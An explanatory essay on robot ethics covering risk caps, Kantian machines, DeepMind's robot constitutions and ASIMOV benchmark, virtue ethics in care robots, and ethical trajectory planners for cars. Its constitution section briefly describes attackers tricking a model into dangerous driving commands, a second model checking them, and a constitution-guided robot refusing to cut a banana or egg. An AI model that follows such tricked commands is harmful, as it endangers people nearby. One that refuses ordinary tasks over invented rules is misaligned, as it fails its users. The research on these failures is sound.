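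The obvious repair is to allow a robot to make a trip only if the chance of injuring someone is below a set limit, say one in a million or less. A company whose robots make two million trips a year at that limit should expect two injuries a year. The chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,000,000, or about 86%. Each trip is permitted, yet the company can be fairly sure it will injure somebody. If we treated the year's trips as a single action, the same limit would forbid them. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem for absolute moral rules in 2006.

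The duty not to injure people doesn't determine whether the limit on a delivery robot's risk of injuring someone should be one in a million or one in ten thousand. If the team picks the number by weighing injuries against deliveries, it has done a utilitarian calculation and written the answer down as a rule. A deontologist could ask instead what risk each person on the pavement could reasonably accept. This question is better for protecting individuals, but it doesn't produce a number either.

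The team must also decide what the limit applies to. Goodall cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's observation that radiation protection includes limits on the dose any one person may receive. A robot company could similarly limit the risk to each person. If the two injuries a year were spread evenly across a town of 100,000 people, each person's annual risk would be one in 50,000. Someone who rides a mobility scooter along the busiest delivery route might face 20 times that, or one in 2,500. Under a limit of one in 10,000 per person, the company would have to change the route to protect her, even though the average risk is well below the limit.

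Absolute rules cause less trouble when they concern what the robot does rather than what might happen as a result. Rules such as "never push a person aside" and "never restrain a patient" don't depend on a probability, and a working robot can always obey them. A ban on restraining Annie is therefore much easier to implement than a ban on harming her.

### Could a robot apply Kant's test itself?

If a robot could derive its duties from Kant's supreme principle, nobody would need to list them for it. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) explores how a computer might do this. Under the formula of universal law, the machine would take a maxim (a personal principle of action), turn it into a rule for everyone, and test the result. It could then sort actions into the forbidden, the permitted and the obligatory, which are also the categories of deontic logic.

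Powers considers three views of how the test works. They give different results for an invented maxim such as "when I am late, I wait on the ramp to save time".

- **Mere consistency.** The machine checks whether the universal rule contradicts itself. "All late robots wait on ramps" contains no contradiction, so the maxim passes.
- **Commonsense practical reasoning.** The machine adds background knowledge, using a logic in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. If it knows that robots need ramps too, it can work out that they would all end up stuck behind one another. The maxim would defeat its own purpose, like Kant's false promise.
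- **Coherency.** The machine compares the maxim with those it already accepts and revises the set if they clash, much as people revise their beliefs. The result depends on which maxims it starts with.

Commonsense reasoning leads to the right answer here, but for a poor reason. If robots could climb kerbs, the maxim would no longer defeat itself, but wheelchair users would still be stuck. The result also depends on how the maxim is worded. "When robot 4417 is late on a Tuesday, it waits on the ramp outside the bank" could become a universal rule with hardly any effect. The robot would need a way to identify which details are morally relevant, which is much of what engineers wanted the test to provide.

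Ryan Tonkens raised a deeper objection in 2009, arguing that building a Kantian machine would itself violate Kant's ethics. In White's summary of the challenge in *Autonomous Reboot*, the machine would have to be "rational" and "free", yet machine ethicists want it to be perfectly ethical and not merely reliable. It seems engineers can't guarantee that a free machine will always do its duty. A free, rational being would also be an end in itself, so making one to deliver groceries would treat it merely as a means.

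One reply is that a robot can apply Kant's test without being the kind of agent Kant had in mind. According to an essay in TIME, Kant's view implies that human intelligence doesn't work by following a series of instructions, as a machine does. On this view, a robot that only follows instructions isn't free, and using it wrongs nobody. Admittedly, such a robot acts only in accordance with duty and never out of duty, a distinction that mattered a great deal to Kant but matters much less to someone who needs the ramp. But if engineers ever built a free and rational machine, Tonkens's objection would apply in full.

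Fink and colleagues instead place the duty on programmers, whose will the robot's actions express. They want the robot to simulate whether one would want an action to become a general law, and to act only if the result fits a consensus reached through public discussion. The community may consider usefulness when it debates its laws, but the robot may not consider it when deciding what to do. This gives the robot's makers a clear responsibility, but also raises again the question of who takes part in the discussion.

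### Robot constitutions

In 2009 roboticists gave a simple reason why they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have removed that obstacle. An engineer can now write rules in ordinary language and include them in the instructions to the model that controls the robot. Sermanet and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call such a set of rules a robot constitution. They tested 339 versions, most of which a model had written or amended, using the following steps:

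1. They took ordinary pictures of homes and offices, filmed by robots or by people wearing cameras.
2. The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a change that would make a scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change.
3. Gemini wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules against the bad ones. A picture with a chainsaw led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
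4. For the best constitutions, a program merged thousands of rules, adding a new one only if it covered something new and caused no ethical conflict.
5. To amend a rule, a model invented a case in which the rule failed, rewrote the rule to cover it, and repeated the process.

Amending a hard constraint can turn it into a rule that weighs one harm against another. To let the robot surgeon operate, the process added the idea of minimising harm to Asimov's First Law. This permits surgery, but it may also allow a robot to injure one person to spare two others, which a hard constraint was supposed to prevent. An exception for operations that patients agree to for their own good would have been safer. Sermanet and colleagues themselves warn that a goal such as maximising the benefit to humanity could hurt individuals.

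To test the constitutions, the researchers built a set of questions called the ASIMOV benchmark, based partly on hospital injury reports. The model read a situation and an instruction, sometimes with a picture, and judged whether the instruction violated the constitution. The researchers compared its answers with people's views on whether the instruction was undesirable. In a second, "adversary" mode, they told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. One constitution in the table took its rules from science fiction, the subject of the companion paper *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025).

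| Constitution | Agreement with people, normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal mode the differences are small. The constitution with the highest average beat Asimov's laws by only 2.6 points, and it is nearly 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. The comparison with no constitution is also inexact, because without one the model had to judge whether the instruction was undesirable. "Do no harm" scored 86.3% on its own, which Sermanet and colleagues think may reflect the model's own values more than those three words.

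The rules made much more difference when the model's values were reversed. Longer, more specific constitutions tended to work better in adversary mode. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can apply a rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" without any idea of what is good. Engineers who want a rule to work even when the model is faulty should therefore write it in terms of physical limits, such as fences and speeds, where they can.

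Interpretation remains a problem because it now depends on the model. On the questions about injuries, the same wording of Asimov's laws scored 87.6% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 92.0% with GPT-4 Turbo. In a live demonstration, the system objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing, though Sermanet and colleagues regard that as a moral question on which people differ. Another generated rule barred robots from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be a nuisance in most buildings but might suit a hospital. Sermanet and colleagues therefore recommend no universal constitution and want people to edit the rules for each place.

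Even with the 87.7% score, the model disagreed with people on about one instruction in eight. A rule written in English is only as reliable as the model that applies it, even if it looks like a hard constraint. One remedy is to have a second model check each command before the robot carries it out. Sermanet and colleagues tried this on seven driving situations in which an attacker had already tricked the first model into giving a dangerous command, such as hitting a pedestrian. The checker caught all seven commands with several of the constitutions, and also with no constitution when the researchers told it to reason step by step and to ignore claims that the situation wasn't real. Seven cases are too few to establish much, and the researchers assumed that nobody had tampered with the checker.

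### Do robots keep the rules they are given?

Later in 2025, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, tested whether models could follow rules about a robot's own body. For example, a model might be given the rule "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and asked to point to the objects in a picture that it could safely lift. Depending on the model, the answers broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. The leading models often failed to apply these simple limits to pictures, even though they named the most likely injury in written scenarios about 92% of the time.

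Asking the models to reason for longer generally helped. Jindal and colleagues got the lowest rate of violations by training a model on 200 examples of listing every object and checking each against the rule. But an engineer can enforce something like a weight limit without a language model, by using a force sensor in the arm to stop the lift. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered design of this sort, with reasoning about safety at the top and collision avoidance at the bottom.

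Newer models do better on some rules. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's tasks, came out in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether such a model refuses unsafe actions, recognises when a task is impossible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Asking for help is a sensible response to vague rules, since a robot that can't tell whether a banana counts as fragile can check with the cook.

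In October 2026, *Inspect Robots* reported how six recent models responded to four unsafe instructions. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. These refusals went beyond a literal reading of Asimov's First Law, which protects only human beings. But refusing in most trials is not a hard constraint, so an engineer who needs a guarantee has to put the limit where the model can't override it.

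*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, argues that passing a general test such as ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't settle what a particular robot may do in a particular building. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever a person comes near, but a hospital robot that did so would be useless. Another weakness of existing tests is that many check only whether a robot accepts or refuses an instruction. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark from November, also examines whether the robot should recover by itself or hand control to a human. If a robot breaks down on a ramp while a person is waiting in the road, refusing an instruction won't solve the problem, and the person needs the robot to get help quickly.

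## What does virtue ethics give a robot engineer?

No list of rules covers everything that can happen on a pavement. When a robot breaks down on a ramp and someone is waiting in the road, a considerate bystander doesn't look up a rule before pushing the robot aside. Virtue ethicists think good conduct depends mostly on character and judgement of this kind. Applied to robots, their theory can support three separate claims:

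- Designers should have virtues such as honesty, courage and care.
- Robots should help the people who use them to keep or gain virtues.
- Robots should themselves act as a virtuous person would.

An engineer can accept any one of these and reject the others. Gorichanaz (2022), in *Designing a Future Worth Wanting*, criticises researchers who complain that nobody knows how to quantify a "courageous algorithm". He replies that virtue ethicists would help people practise courage instead of trying to create one. Some roboticists do want to give the machine a character, and they need a different defence.

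### Should an engineer build robots that replace workers?

Suppose a company asks an engineer to design a machine that lifts nursing-home residents out of bed, a job that now takes two carers. Marshall (2023), in *A Roboticist's Guide to the Engineering Ethics of Job Automation*, examines whether engineers may develop new machines to replace workers, and whether they may use existing ones to do so. He cites evidence that automation harms workers. Workers' share of US national income fell from 65% in 1948 to 58% in 2016, and one economist attributes more than half of the fall to automation. He also cites a study which found that a new robot displaces nearly twice as many jobs in poorer regions as in richer ones.

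Marshall first applies Kant's test to the maxim "I will work to create technology that eliminates jobs". If everyone acted on it, all jobs would eventually disappear, including the roboticist's, so the maxim fails. But he notes that the engineer could describe the same work as creating technology that makes its owners richer, and that maxim passes. He then uses another of Kant's formulations, which requires that the maxim could be a law of nature. He argues that a practice that impoverishes most members of a species could not be such a law, so roboticists have a duty not to develop new job-replacing technology unless something like a universal basic income protects the workers. Using existing technology is permissible because today's machines can't eliminate every job.

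That last distinction is hard to defend, because a carer who loses her job to an old model of lifting machine is no better off than one who loses it to a new model. The argument about the species also relies on how badly people would fare, so it looks more utilitarian than Kantian.

In Marshall's utilitarian example, an engineer who wants to leave the laboratory without putting the tools away must weigh an early evening against the annoyance of colleagues. For the lifting machine, a utilitarian would count lost wages, the back injuries the machine prevents, and whatever the residents gain or lose. The answer could differ from one nursing home to the next.

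Marshall draws on Aristotle, who held that each virtue lies between two extremes, as courage lies between cowardice and foolhardiness. A truthful roboticist can't look only at the benefits of automation, and an aspiring one wants to succeed, but not regardless of the harm to others. Prudence, the ability to foresee the likely results of a choice, guides the other virtues. Marshall concludes that a courageous and aspiring engineer will avoid job-replacing technology, "barring extraordinary circumstances", and that campaigning for policies to protect workers would also be virtuous.

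This conclusion is too strong. Marshall himself reports disagreement about the effects of automation. In the 1960s a committee that included two Nobel laureates warned that computers and robots were breaking the link between jobs and incomes, but the average American worker then prospered for several decades. Even if industrial robots have harmed workers overall, the engineer still needs to know what this machine will do. It might protect carers' backs in a home that can't fill its vacancies, or a home might buy it to dismiss one carer from every night shift. Neither situation is extraordinary, and a truthful engineer would have to find out which one applies.

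Refusing may not be the most courageous choice either. An engineer who stays can argue for a machine that needs a carer beside the bed, whereas a replacement might not care. Marshall cites the view that individual roboticists have no duty to refrain, because their refusal would make little difference. A virtue ethicist can reply that a cruel act is still cruel even if someone else would have done it. But this reply works only if building the machine is wrong.

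Whether the job is worth keeping also matters. Spencer (2022), in *Automation and Well-Being*, separates forecasts of job losses from the question of whether automating work is good. The economist John Maynard Keynes hoped that machines would eventually free people to learn how to live well. Few people would accuse an engineer of bad character for automating bomb disposal. Marshall's virtues therefore support the narrower conclusion that an engineer should find out who will lose work, tell the client plainly, and turn down projects whose main purpose is to move income from workers to owners.

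### Can robots change their users' character?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that practising care develops the carer's own character, so carers who keep their jobs may still lose something if robots take over part of the caring. In *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) she draws on Aristotelian, Confucian and Buddhist ethics to list twelve "technomoral" virtues that people need to live well with new technology. They include courage, honesty, justice, humility and self-control, as well as care, empathy, civility and magnanimity, which concern how people treat one another. The other three are perspective and flexibility, which help people judge unfamiliar situations, and technomoral wisdom.

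Vallor prefers virtues to fixed rules or forecasts because nobody can predict how technology will develop. Gorichanaz gives the example of asking in 2005 whether it would be good for everyone to be on Facebook. This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt that a calculation or rule can settle such questions permanently. But virtuous people can't see the future either, so uncertainty also limits prudence if prudence includes foreseeing likely results, as it does in Marshall's account. A review of *Technology and the Virtues* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews praises the book but calls its framework "highly abstract", with most of the content still to be determined. An engineer who wants a nursing home robot to promote magnanimity would first need to know what magnanimity involves in that setting.

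Vallor's worry about carers is easier to turn into a design question. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2014) argues that practical wisdom and good character depend on moral skills, and that technology can cause people to lose them. A carer learns through practice to tell whether a silent resident is tired, frightened or offended. If a robot takes over the conversations, the carer gets less practice. Vallor thinks technology could also strengthen these skills, but that market and cultural forces don't currently favour this.

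*Socially assistive robots and meaningful work* (Voinea and Wangmo, 2025) reviews evidence on both sides. Two earlier reviews found that robots can reduce carers' physical workload, which might leave more time for comforting and talking to residents. But studies of robots that help with eating, washing and moving found that carers still had to supervise. James Wright's long study of Japanese care homes found that robots created extra work, because staff had to set up, move, clean and watch over them. A lifting robot called Hug reduced physical contact between carers and residents, and Paro, a robotic seal, reduced their one-to-one time together.

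This evidence shows that carers can lose opportunities to practise care, but not that they become less caring. Voinea and Wangmo also describe "empathy fatigue", in which exhausted carers become less able to empathise. A robot that spares them the heaviest lifting might therefore protect their compassion, provided the home doesn't then give each carer more residents.

Voinea and Wangmo recommend that robots take over strenuous tasks and leave carers the work that needs empathy and judgement. An engineer can test whether a robot does this by measuring how many minutes a week each carer spends with residents and how many on the equipment, before and after the robot arrives. Minutes are a crude substitute for character, but they can be counted. If a lifting robot saves 60 minutes of lifting but needs 80 minutes of cleaning, charging and repairs, the design has failed, even if it lifts residents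 safely.

Other researchers hope that robots can make people better. Cappuccio, Sandoval and colleagues call this approach "virtuous robotics" in *Can Robots Make us Better Humans*. They consider it technically feasible because the user does the moral thinking, so the robot doesn't need complex decision-making abilities. For example, a robot could remind a user of their goal to drink less without having its own view about alcohol.

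The clearest example in UNSW's *To the future* (2020) is Kaspar, a child-sized robot for children with autism and learning difficulties. It says "that hurts" when a child hits it and "that feels good" when the child touches it gently. Its software only needs to tell a blow from a gentle touch. Roboticist Mari Velonaki stresses that Kaspar doesn't replace therapists, families or schools.

Honesty is also a virtue, though, and Kaspar can't feel pain, so a child might learn to be gentle by believing something false. The benefit may justify this for some children, particularly if a therapist is there to explain. A more honest design would have Kaspar say "hitting hurts people". This might teach the lesson less well, but a team could test both versions.

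*Robotics Aids for Character Building* (Cappuccio, Sandoval et al., 2021) introduces a collection of studies with some encouraging results. In one, children who played with a robot learned recycling habits. In another, robots helped autistic children to engage with others and maintain social attention. But a virtue is supposed to go deeper than a habit. To show that a robot had made a child more conscientious, researchers would need to check whether the child still recycles months later with no robot watching, and whether the child is conscientious about other things too. Sandoval thinks that social robots are probably the second-best way to cultivate virtue, after other people. He prefers them to phone apps, and the evidence UNSW mentions for this is his own experience of trying some exercise and meditation apps.

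In the same collection, Sparrow, who imagined the robot-run nursing home, argues that robots can encourage vice but can't help people develop virtue. Kicking a robot could make someone crueller even if stroking one doesn't make them kinder, because the two traits may require different things. Someone can be cruel by enjoying the thought of another's suffering, even if nobody suffers. Kindness involves noticing what someone needs, and a robot that says "that hurts" needs nothing. On this view, Kaspar gives children at most a rehearsal for kindness. A rehearsal could still help, as practice on a dummy helps people learn first aid.

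It is also unclear whether cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to people. Another study in the collection looked at how aggressive attitudes towards robots are related to a desire for dominance and to seeing robots as intelligent. A correlation can't show whether abusing robots makes people aggressive or aggressive people abuse robots. Engineers should therefore be careful about copying Kaspar's response. If a delivery robot cried out when someone tipped it over, some people might stop, but others might find it funnier and do it again.

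### Can engineers give a robot a character?

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) tried to build something like character into a robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident postpones the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the medicine is still there. It can alert a care worker, remind the resident again, or just record the missed dose. Alerting a care worker may protect the resident's health but interferes with their freedom to refuse.

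Three numbers represent the robot's character. They set how much it values the resident's autonomy, how much it values the resident's wellbeing, and how much risk it will accept. The software then evaluates each possible action as follows:

1. It checks the action against two rules, which are to obey the resident and to report any resident who acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine.
2. It scores the action for autonomy and wellbeing. Recording a missed dose scores 0.5 for autonomy, for example, while alerting a care worker scores −0.7. The wellbeing score depends on how important the medicine is and how many doses the resident has missed.
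3. It finds the three most similar cases in a store of expert opinions, which came from a practitioner with more than ten years' experience of elder care. Each opinion includes whether the action is acceptable and which value the expert wanted to protect.
4. If the rules and the expert agree, the software follows them. If they disagree, it uses the character settings to decide whether to take the expert's side.

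Suppose the expert would break the reporting rule to respect the resident's autonomy. The robot agrees only if the action supports autonomy enough, and the more the robot values autonomy, the less support it requires. The wellbeing score must also stay above (C − 10)/10, where C is the robot's wellbeing setting. With C = 9 the limit is −0.1, so the robot accepts hardly any loss of wellbeing, but with C = 3 it is −0.7. The risk must not exceed (e^(R/4.17) − 1)/10, where R is the risk setting, which gives a limit of about 0.06 when R is 2 and 0.58 when R is 8.

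Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters in a computer simulation. The simulated resident kept postponing and acknowledging reminders but never took the medicine. The six cases combined three medicines of differing importance (a painkiller, blood pressure medicine or insulin) with either no earlier missed doses or two. The settings mattered, as two of the cases show.

| Robot's character | Painkiller, no earlier missed doses | Insulin, no earlier missed doses |
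|---|---|---|
| Values autonomy, cautious | Keeps reminding | Alerts care worker at once |
| Values autonomy, accepts risk | Reminds again, then records | Alerts care worker at once |
| Moderate on all three settings | Reminds again, then records | Alerts care worker at once |
| Values wellbeing, accepts risk | Reminds again, then alerts care worker | Alerts care worker at once |

In three of the six cases, all four robots did the same thing, because the expert agreed with the rules. This is a sensible safeguard, since no setting could make the robot ignore a missed dose of insulin.

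Two ethicists then rated the behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable), and 47 of their 48 ratings were 3 or higher. But Ramanayake and Nallur had asked them to take the robot's character into account, so a robot could score well for being consistent with it. In one case, one ethicist wanted the robots that valued autonomy most to overrule the expert. The only rating of 2 went to a robot that kept asking the resident to take a painkiller, which most people would consider nagging whatever the settings were meant to achieve.

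These settings probably don't amount to virtues. The robot has no counterpart to honesty or patience, and its two values work much like the weights in a utilitarian program. A nursing home can also choose a character that gives little weight to residents' autonomy, and nobody would call that a virtue. The closest link to virtue ethics is the store of expert cases, because people also learn virtue from good examples. Ramanayake and Nallur say that the simulation is deliberately simple and not for real-world use. The software's practical strength is that it logs which rule it broke and which expert cases it relied on, so a care worker can challenge the decision.

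Constantinescu and Crisp (2022), in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?*, argue that AI systems can behave virtuously but can't really be virtuous. For Aristotle, a virtuous person chooses a good act for the right reasons. The medicine robot may do what a caring nurse would do, but it doesn't care whether the resident lives. *The Aristotelian robot*, an essay by an engineer and a philosopher, is more hopeful and calls Aristotle's ethics the most promising basis for moral robots. But it also holds that morality involves feeling before reason, which makes the task harder for anyone building a machine without feelings.

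Ryan Tonkens, who argued that building a Kantian machine would violate Kant's ethics, made a similar objection to virtuous machines in 2012. He argued that creating them would conflict with central principles of virtue ethics, so anyone who accepts the theory shouldn't build them. A robot with real patience, courage and a sense of justice, for example, would presumably have a life of its own that could go well or badly, and a just person wouldn't create such a being to spend its life handing out pills. The objection doesn't apply to the medicine robot, which has only three numbers and no life that could go badly. Tonkens allowed that virtue ethics might help engineers design simpler systems that are sensitive to ethical considerations.

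### Does virtue ethics tell an engineer what to do?

Critics have long complained that virtue ethics gives no guidance. "Do what a virtuous person would do" seems useless to anyone who doesn't already know what that is, and an engineer can't put it in a specification. Rosalind Hursthouse replied in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) that the theory provides plenty of rules, because every virtue yields an instruction, such as "be honest", and every vice a prohibition, such as "do not be cruel".

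She is right that these are rules, and they are no vaguer than a deontologist's ban on "harm". They can also draw attention to faults that a safety standard would miss. An engineer who checks the medicine robot only for injuries might approve endless reminders, but one who asks whether it is patient or considerate probably wouldn't. The team still has to make such rules more precise before putting them into a specification.

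| Rule | A requirement the team could test | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | Tell the resident before reporting a missed dose | Whether to report it at all |
| Be patient | Give at most three reminders for each dose | Why three and not five |
| Do not be cruel | Never use threats or shame to persuade | What this resident finds shaming |

The reply helps most with the middle column, where the name of a virtue suggests what to look for. The right-hand column needs a judgement about how much a missed dose matters, and evidence, such as how residents react to a fourth reminder. Hursthouse could accept this, because she thinks ethics requires practical wisdom, which no set of rules can replace. But the robot lacks practical wisdom, so the people writing the specification have to supply it in advance.

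An engineer could also give the instruction "be honest" directly to a language model that controls the robot. As with the robot constitutions, a rule this general relies on the model's own values. Virtue rules are therefore a poor choice for any requirement that must hold even when the model is faulty.

The rules can also conflict. Suppose a resident with dementia asks the robot when her husband, who died years ago, will be home. Telling her the truth may make her grieve as if for the first time, but saying "soon" is a lie. Hursthouse thinks some conflicts of this kind are only apparent, and that a wise person can see how to resolve them. A good carer might ask the resident about her husband and listen, which is neither dishonest nor cruel. A robot may not be able to judge when that will comfort her, so the team could require it to call a carer, and the home would then need one on duty.

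## Can one robot follow more than one theory?

An engineer can build more than one theory into a robot. A care robot could obey a rule against restraining residents, weigh the benefits of another reminder, and leave the hardest conversations to a carer with practical wisdom. Researchers have combined theories mainly by applying them in a fixed order, giving each a weight, or learning the balance from cases that ethicists have judged.

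### Forbid, cap, then add up

A team can add a risk cap to the filter that removes forbidden options. The planner then also drops every option that puts anyone at more than a set level of risk, and picks the option with the highest total welfare from whatever is left. Engineers call this constrained optimisation:

maximise Σ Wᵢ(a)
subject to: *a* is not forbidden, and rᵢ(a) ≤ c for every person *i*

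Here Wᵢ(a) is the effect of option *a* on person *i*'s welfare, rᵢ(a) is that person's yearly risk of injury, and *c* is the cap.

Suppose a company can send its delivery robots along the High Street, through a park or round a ring road. None of the routes involves a forbidden act, and the cap is again one in 10,000 a year. (The numbers are invented.)

| Route | Total welfare | Highest yearly risk to one person | Result |
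|---|---|---|---|
| High Street | +900 | 1 in 2,500 | Over the cap |
| Park | +700 | 1 in 20,000 | Chosen |
| Ring road | +400 | 1 in 50,000 | Allowed, but lower total |

The High Street, the busiest route, has the highest total welfare, but the mobility scooter rider there would again face four times the permitted risk, so the company has to use the park. Protecting her lowers total welfare by 200 units. A utilitarian would object that the High Street's total already included the risk to her.

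A less obvious weakness of the cap is that the company gains by using up all the risk it allows. If risk rises in proportion to the number of trips, the company could send a quarter of its robots along the High Street. The scooter rider's risk would then be exactly one in 10,000, and the total would rise to 0.25 × 900 + 0.75 × 700 = 750. If three companies did the same, her risk would be three in 10,000, even though each had kept to its cap.

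People who work with radiation have had to deal with both problems. International guidance on radiation protection has three principles:

- **Justification.** Nobody should introduce a source of radiation unless it does more good than harm.
- **Optimisation.** Whoever runs the source must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even when they are already below the limit.
- **Individual dose limits.** A member of the public may receive at most 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources together, not counting medical treatment. Regulators set lower ceilings for single sources, so that someone who lives near two of them stays within the limit.

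Sven Ove Hansson noted that radiation protection combines all three ethical theories. As Goodall reports it, justification corresponds to virtue ethics, optimisation to utilitarianism and dose limits to deontology. Goodall expects automated vehicles to need a combination of theories too.

The match between justification and virtue is the weakest, because checking that something does more good than harm sounds utilitarian. The match makes more sense if we think of a conscientious engineer, who would ask whether a street needs delivery robots before planning their routes. For the scooter rider, optimisation may matter more, because it would oblige the company to keep looking for ways to reduce her risk after it had met the cap.

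Sometimes the bans and the cap rule out every option. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, mention three ways to handle this: choose the least objectionable option, ask a human, or put off the decision. A delivery company can cancel a trip, but a car already travelling at speed can only choose the least objectionable path.

### A car that weighs several principles

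A planner from the Technical University of Munich handles that case by combining a cap with weights. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that generates many possible paths for a car at each time step and estimates the risk to every road user on each path. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, which is scored from 0 (none) to 1 (the greatest possible). A neural network predicts where other people will go. The harm estimate is based on American crash data and depends on factors such as mass, speed and angle of impact. By design, it excludes age, gender and damage to property.

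The planner sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless every path does. It scores the remaining paths on risk, progress and comfort. If no acceptable path exists, it considers only risk. The core of the risk score, where lower is better, is:

J = w_B × (average risk) + w_E × (average gap between people's risks) + w_M × (worst harm)^γ

The average is the utilitarian part, the gap represents equality, and the worst harm represents Rawls's concern for the worst off. The worst-harm term does not account for how likely the harm is, so it would outweigh the others if the exponent γ did not shrink it. A further term gives less weight to the risk to someone who caused the danger, such as a pedestrian who runs out in front of the car. Geisslinger and colleagues did not test that term, because the road users in their simulations never react to the car.

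Imagine a car driving between a cyclist and a lorry (again with invented numbers).

| | Path near the cyclist | Path near the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Cyclist's risk | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Average risk | 0.0040 | 0.0045 |
| Gap | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Worst harm | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A planner that used only the average would drive near the cyclist. The other two terms favour the path near the lorry, and the planner chooses that path when all three terms have equal weight.

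Equal weights can also make the planner prefer a path that is worse for one person and better for nobody. Suppose a third path leaves the cyclist's risk at 0.007 and the worst harm at 0.7, but raises the passenger's risk from 0.001 to 0.003. The average rises by 0.001 and the gap falls by 0.002, so the planner prefers this path to the first one. Philosophers call this levelling down, and this formula allows it whenever w_E is more than half of w_B. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their first tests, but only as an example, and said that society should decide the real ones.

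Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, took the weights from an online survey instead. Each of 247 respondents answered nine questions about how to divide risk between two people. On average, their answers implied weights of 53.5% for average risk, 34.7% for the worst harm and 11.7% for equality. The equality weight is low enough to avoid levelling down. Geisslinger then compared six planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios and added up the harm from all the collisions.

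| What the planner minimises | Harm to the car's occupants | Harm to others | Part of that to pedestrians, cyclists and similar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Its own occupants' risk | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Average risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Gaps in risk | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst harm | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
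| All three, with survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

The combined planner caused less than half as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists as the selfish one. But the purely utilitarian planner protected those groups nearly as well and did slightly better overall. Most of the improvement came from counting people outside the car, and very little from adding the other principles. The planner that minimised only the worst harm did badly even for pedestrians, presumably because it ignored how likely each collision was.

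Limiting risk made more difference than the mixture. When Geisslinger added a maximum acceptable risk of 0.00001 to the combined planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. With a limit ten times stricter, it rose to 12.73, probably because driving slowly or stopping can cause a crash when nobody else reacts. In one example, a car with no limit overtook a slow scooter on a country road despite heavy oncoming traffic, but stayed behind it once a limit was added.

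Many of the scenarios in these simulations were deliberately dangerous, and some may have been impossible to get through without a collision. Because the simulations don't represent ordinary traffic, they are better for comparing planners than for predicting injuries.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticized the design in a comment, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo objected that the planner took some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other.

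Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's point of view. A driver being overtaken in their blind spot can't predict what the car will do next, even if the car's sensors show plenty of room. They built a planner that also estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car, and ran it in 683 simulated scenarios. Compared with considering only the car's perspective, averaging the two perspectives cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%, but raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. Considering only the other road users' perspectives gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in much more danger for little extra benefit to the others.

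This improves the measurement, but the car can still only estimate what other people can see. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set the level of uncertainty by hand because models that predict it are at an early stage.

### Learning the balance from judged cases

Many people have a firm view about a particular case, even if few could say whether equality deserves a weight of 12% or 20%. So Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had a program infer the trade-off between duties from ethicists' verdicts on such cases. Their team had started with a purely utilitarian program called Jeremy. Goodall explains that Jeremy multiplied the intensity, duration and probability of each outcome's utility. The team then moved on to programs with several duties, including a medical adviser called MedEthEx.

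MedEthEx dealt with patients who refuse treatment. A health worker can accept the refusal or challenge it, and each option gets a whole-number score for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. In 2006 the Andersons reported that these scores allowed 18 cases. They gave the program the verdicts on four, and it found a rule that matched ethicists' verdicts on the other 14. Under this rule, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if it would lead to any harm or a serious loss of benefit.

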